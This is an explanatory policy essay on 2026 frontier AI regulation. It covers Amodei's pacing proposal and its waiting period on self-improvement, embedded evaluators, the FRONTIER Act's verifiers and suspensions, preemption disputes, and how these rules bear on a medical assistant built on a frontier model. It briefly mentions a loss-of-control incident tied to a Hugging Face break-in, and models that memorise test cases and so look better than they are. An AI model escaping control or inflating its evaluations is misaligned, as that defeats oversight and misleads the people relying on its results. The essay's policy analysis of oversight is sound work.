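The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, has more governments behind it but is just as weak. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

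Britain wants a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposal has no text yet, so it is unclear whether it would be binding.

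### Amodei's five principles

Amodei had already asked for more than voluntary review in June 2026, when he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for the government to be able to block dangerous models, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements (summarised in Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026). The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

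1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a frontier model when it starts training the model or using it internally, not just when it releases the model. It would also disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outsiders would test each model and could block its release or its training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require the inside access for outsiders that Amodei proposed in September.
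4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety and security.

The newest idea is a "speed limit", or waiting period. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. During those 14 days, Anthropic's staff may still use the new model for safety and security work.

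How much a wait slows a company depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose that research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. The company keeps working with the old model in the meantime, so a wait of *w* days costs it

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days of work at the new speed. If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait costs just over 2 days and a 90-day wait costs 15. If it makes research three times as fast, the costs are about 9 and 60 days. The rule therefore costs little while AI contributes little and more as self-improvement speeds up. It also limits the number of rounds. However fast training became, a company could complete at most four rounds of self-improvement a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait. With 14 days, it could complete 26.

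The rule would need a firm definition of "significantly more capable". Otherwise, a company could more than double a model's capability through twenty upgrades of 4% each without ever triggering a wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. The exemption for safety work is harder to police, since the same agent may write code for both safety tests and training runs.

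The speed limit is attractive to people who also want fast adoption because it restricts only what the developer's own researchers do with a new model. A clinic could start using that model on the first day. The second and fifth principles could delay clinics because they allow a regulator to block deployment.

Anthropic has made other sacrifices. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could reverse them at any time. They show that a leading company can withstand a short delay, but not that it would accept a long one.

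Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but thinks much of it lacks force. He argues that a company could write a risk assessment that satisfies the law without revealing much, and he cites Anthropic itself, which wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps another for its own decisions. He also argues that the leading companies already test their models and let outsiders test them, but that testing changes nothing unless a bad result has consequences.

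That second complaint is only partly fair, since Amodei wants testers to have the power to block a model. But he doesn't say in his outline which test results would trigger a block. Mowshowitz also notices a gap in Amodei's case against a pause, an idea Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable". If the main reason is that authoritarian states might get ahead, Amodei should be willing to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included them.

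Fist and Khan, writing for the think tank Institute for Progress in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, would start with less regulation. They think it is very uncertain how soon companies will automate AI research. They recommend measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated but would let the government slow development if it had to. One such measure may already exist, since Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

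### What embedded evaluators can see

An ordinary outside tester receives a finished model, often for a few days, and sees only what the model does. An embedded evaluator can also talk to staff, read internal documents and watch how the company uses a model before releasing it. That access matters most for recursive self-improvement, because that process happens entirely inside the company.

Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, this kind of access in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an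 agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Through this arrangement, METR published a finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it. Nobody outside the company could have measured this reliably, and a regulator would need this kind of figure to set a waiting period.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised. He doesn't suspect bad intent, since companies have trade secrets to protect and giving outsiders full access is expensive and annoying. But partial access limits what an evaluator can conclude. If six people see most of a company's work and find nothing wrong, there may still be a problem in the part the company chose not to show them.

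Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors also makes the present arrangement sound stronger than it is. An AI company can choose its inspector, restrict the scope of an inspection or end it, while a bank can do none of these. A law could change that, and Illinois has gone part of the way. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. The auditors have to be competent, free of conflicts of interest and willing to publish a report. But they check whether the company complied with its own framework and the law, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

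### A federal bill and the fight over preemption

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026, would give the US government more power than any state has. It covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP, like the state laws, but sorts companies mainly by how much they spend on developing AI. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers:

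- All frontier developers would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
- Developers that had spent at least $1 billion in the past three years, with revenue above $50 million, would also publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- Those that had spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also need a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time.

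A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and for 90 days at a time after a formal finding. The penalty for violating such an order would be up to $10 million a day. These powers answer much of Mowshowitz's complaint about force. The bill also treats loss of control as a critical incident in itself, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in to the government.

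Its standard for acceptable risk is much weaker than it sounds. The verifier asks whether a company has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, the benefits of superintelligence outweigh even a 97% chance of extinction. A verifier who reasoned this way could approve almost anything, while one who gave great weight to future generations might reject every frontier model. Congress would have to specify which harms and benefits count, and how much.

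The fiercest dispute is about federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. On November 19, Trahan published a revised outline with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the change.

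Industry groups want one set of rules for the whole country. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions.

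Even if the estimate is right, it is a poor argument against frontier laws. SB 53 places no duties on a hospital that buys software, and the three state laws cover only a few developers. Those developers don't train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state effectively sets the national standard. The savings from adoption would have to come from uniform rules for the many companies that sell and use AI products.

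Mowshowitz likewise sees room for preemption in everyday matters such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety, but none for frontier regulation, where he thinks states must be free to respond to new dangers. Amodei also wants a federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and insists that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, would divide the work the other way round. He said at a debate in December that states should keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). This division makes sense because a runaway AI agent wouldn't be confined to one state, but it makes less sense while there is no federal frontier law. Fiefia's frontier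 bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

An earlier federal draft, from June 2026, was nearly the opposite of what supporters of the two-part position want. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how it would have suspended for three years state laws on how companies build AI models, while leaving in place state laws on how people use AI. Developers would have faced only federal rules, while clinics would still have faced different rules in each state. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that this would turn a floor into a ceiling. Fiefia objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI". The draft did include federal audits and incident reports,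 but states could not have added their own requirements if those proved too weak.

A federal floor is also hard to apply, because someone has to decide which law is stricter. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours but no audits, while federal law allows 72 hours and requires a yearly audit. The state law is stricter on reporting but weaker on audits. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying that the laws be compared duty by duty.

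Neither the president nor any agency has settled whether federal law overrides state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already preempts some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, disputes that either has the authority to override these laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes a federal minimum that states can exceed more likely than a limit on what states can require, though Trump would still have to sign the bill.

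### What each version asks for

The table compares the versions of the position with existing law. Many supporters have said little about product rules, so some entries in that column are inferences from their broader views.

| Version | Product rules | Frontier rules | Closest existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | Evidence of control before sale, as for medicines | A ban until scientists agree on safety and the public strongly supports development | None; the EU bans some kinds of AI system, such as those for social scoring, but not superintelligence |
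| Halt by treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Existing models stay in use | Caps on training compute, inspection of chips and limits on research | None |
| Pace the frontier (Amodei) | No special changes; companies stay liable for carelessness | The five principles | EU duties and, from 2028, Illinois's audits |
| Pause first, then negotiate (Lifland and colleagues) | Not specified | A halt to AI research and development while the US seeks a deal with China | None |
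| Shift computing to use (Zuckerberg, Thayer) | Faster approval of new treatments | No coordinated slowdown; Thayer adds a 75% share for users | None; the White House Accord provides evaluators but no required share |
| Accelerate defences (Buterin) | Liability for users, companies and developers | The same liability, with deep cuts in computing power as a last resort | Ordinary liability law |

Only pacing has much support in existing law, but the law lacks the two elements of it that would slow a company, the speed limit and the capability thresholds. No legislature has adopted the proposed limits on perplexity, which would fit the fifth principle.

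The strictest version of the frontier rules also includes the strictest product rules. Under Tegmark's standard, a company would have to show that it could control a clinical chatbot before selling it, which is more than the FDA requires of software it exempts from device law. Someone who wants clinics to adopt such chatbots quickly may therefore prefer to combine the Future of Life Institute's ban with Zuckerberg's attitude to approvals, and the two are compatible.

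The EU comes closest to addressing both fast adoption and caution in a single law, which sets separate duties for medical AI and frontier models, but it does more for caution than for speed. The United States does more for speed. The FDA has relaxed its rules for clinical software, and state laws mostly require frontier developers to publish their safety plans.

### One model inside a medical product

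Suppose the assistant that recommends blood pressure drugs is built on a general-purpose model that a frontier developer trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A smaller company, the supplier, fine-tunes the model and sells the assistant to clinics in California and Germany.

In California, the developer publishes a transparency report before release. In the EU, it notifies the Commission, assesses systemic risks and gives the supplier technical documentation about the model's abilities and limits. None of this requires the developer to test whether the model recommends the right drug to a patient with damaged kidneys. Device law makes the supplier responsible for that test, but the supplier can't see the training data. It therefore may not know whether the data included its test cases, which the model could have memorised, making it look better than it is.

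A company that fine-tunes another developer's model may count as a developer itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, it takes on a model developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here that would be about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than a supplier would use to train a model on blood pressure. The FRONTIER Act would count "substantial" modifications toward its threshold and leave the definition of "substantial" to a later rule. Until that rule is issued, a small medical company might not know whether it had become a frontier developer.

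Suppose the assistant recommends a harmful drug and a patient ends up in hospital. In both California and Germany, the supplier has to report the injury to the device regulator. The developer has nothing to report in California, because one injury falls far short of a catastrophe. In Germany, the developer may also have to report it, since a serious incident under the AI Act can include serious harm to one person's health. Two companies would then report the same injury to two authorities. This duplication adds work, but it may also reveal that five products built on the same model have the same fault, whereas in the United States each supplier would see only its own cases.

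The rules work least well when the developer changes the underlying model. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an update reduces harmful recommendations from 100 to 80 per 10,000 patients but increases them from 2 to 20 among the 200 who are pregnant. The developer's transparency report would cover capabilities and catastrophic risks, and almost certainly not this increase. The supplier is responsible for finding it and for deciding whether the change is large enough to need a new review. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance, but a supplier can't write a detailed plan for changes that another company will make.

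A careful supplier would insist on a contract that keeps the old version of a model available until the supplier has finished testing the new one. The EU's AI Act will eventually help by requiring makers of high-risk systems and the companies that supply them to have a written agreement on information and technical access, but this won't apply to medical devices before August 2028. In the United States, such terms depend on bargaining, and a small medical company has little power over a frontier developer.

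A regulator may also cut off access to a model. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and withdrew the controls by the end of the month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a legal technology firm sued. A clinic whose assistant ran on one of those models would have lost it as suddenly as the firm did. A 45-day suspension under the FRONTIER Act could have the same effect, perhaps for a good reason unrelated to medicine. Regulators could reduce the damage by letting approved medical products keep running on a suspended model under supervision, unless that use was itself dangerous. Device regulators could also ask suppliers to show that clinics can work safely without the assistant for several weeks.

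If the patient sues, the supplier is the obvious defendant. The developer can reply that it sold a general-purpose model and the supplier chose to use it for medicine. Under Amodei's proposal, courts would divide responsibility according to fault, so a developer that changed the model without warning could owe part of the damages. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, goes further. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product, without proving that either was careless. The patient still has to show that the model was defective, which will be difficult if the developer has since replaced it. Suppliers should therefore record which version produced each recommendation, and developers should keep old versions long enough for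 a court to have them tested.
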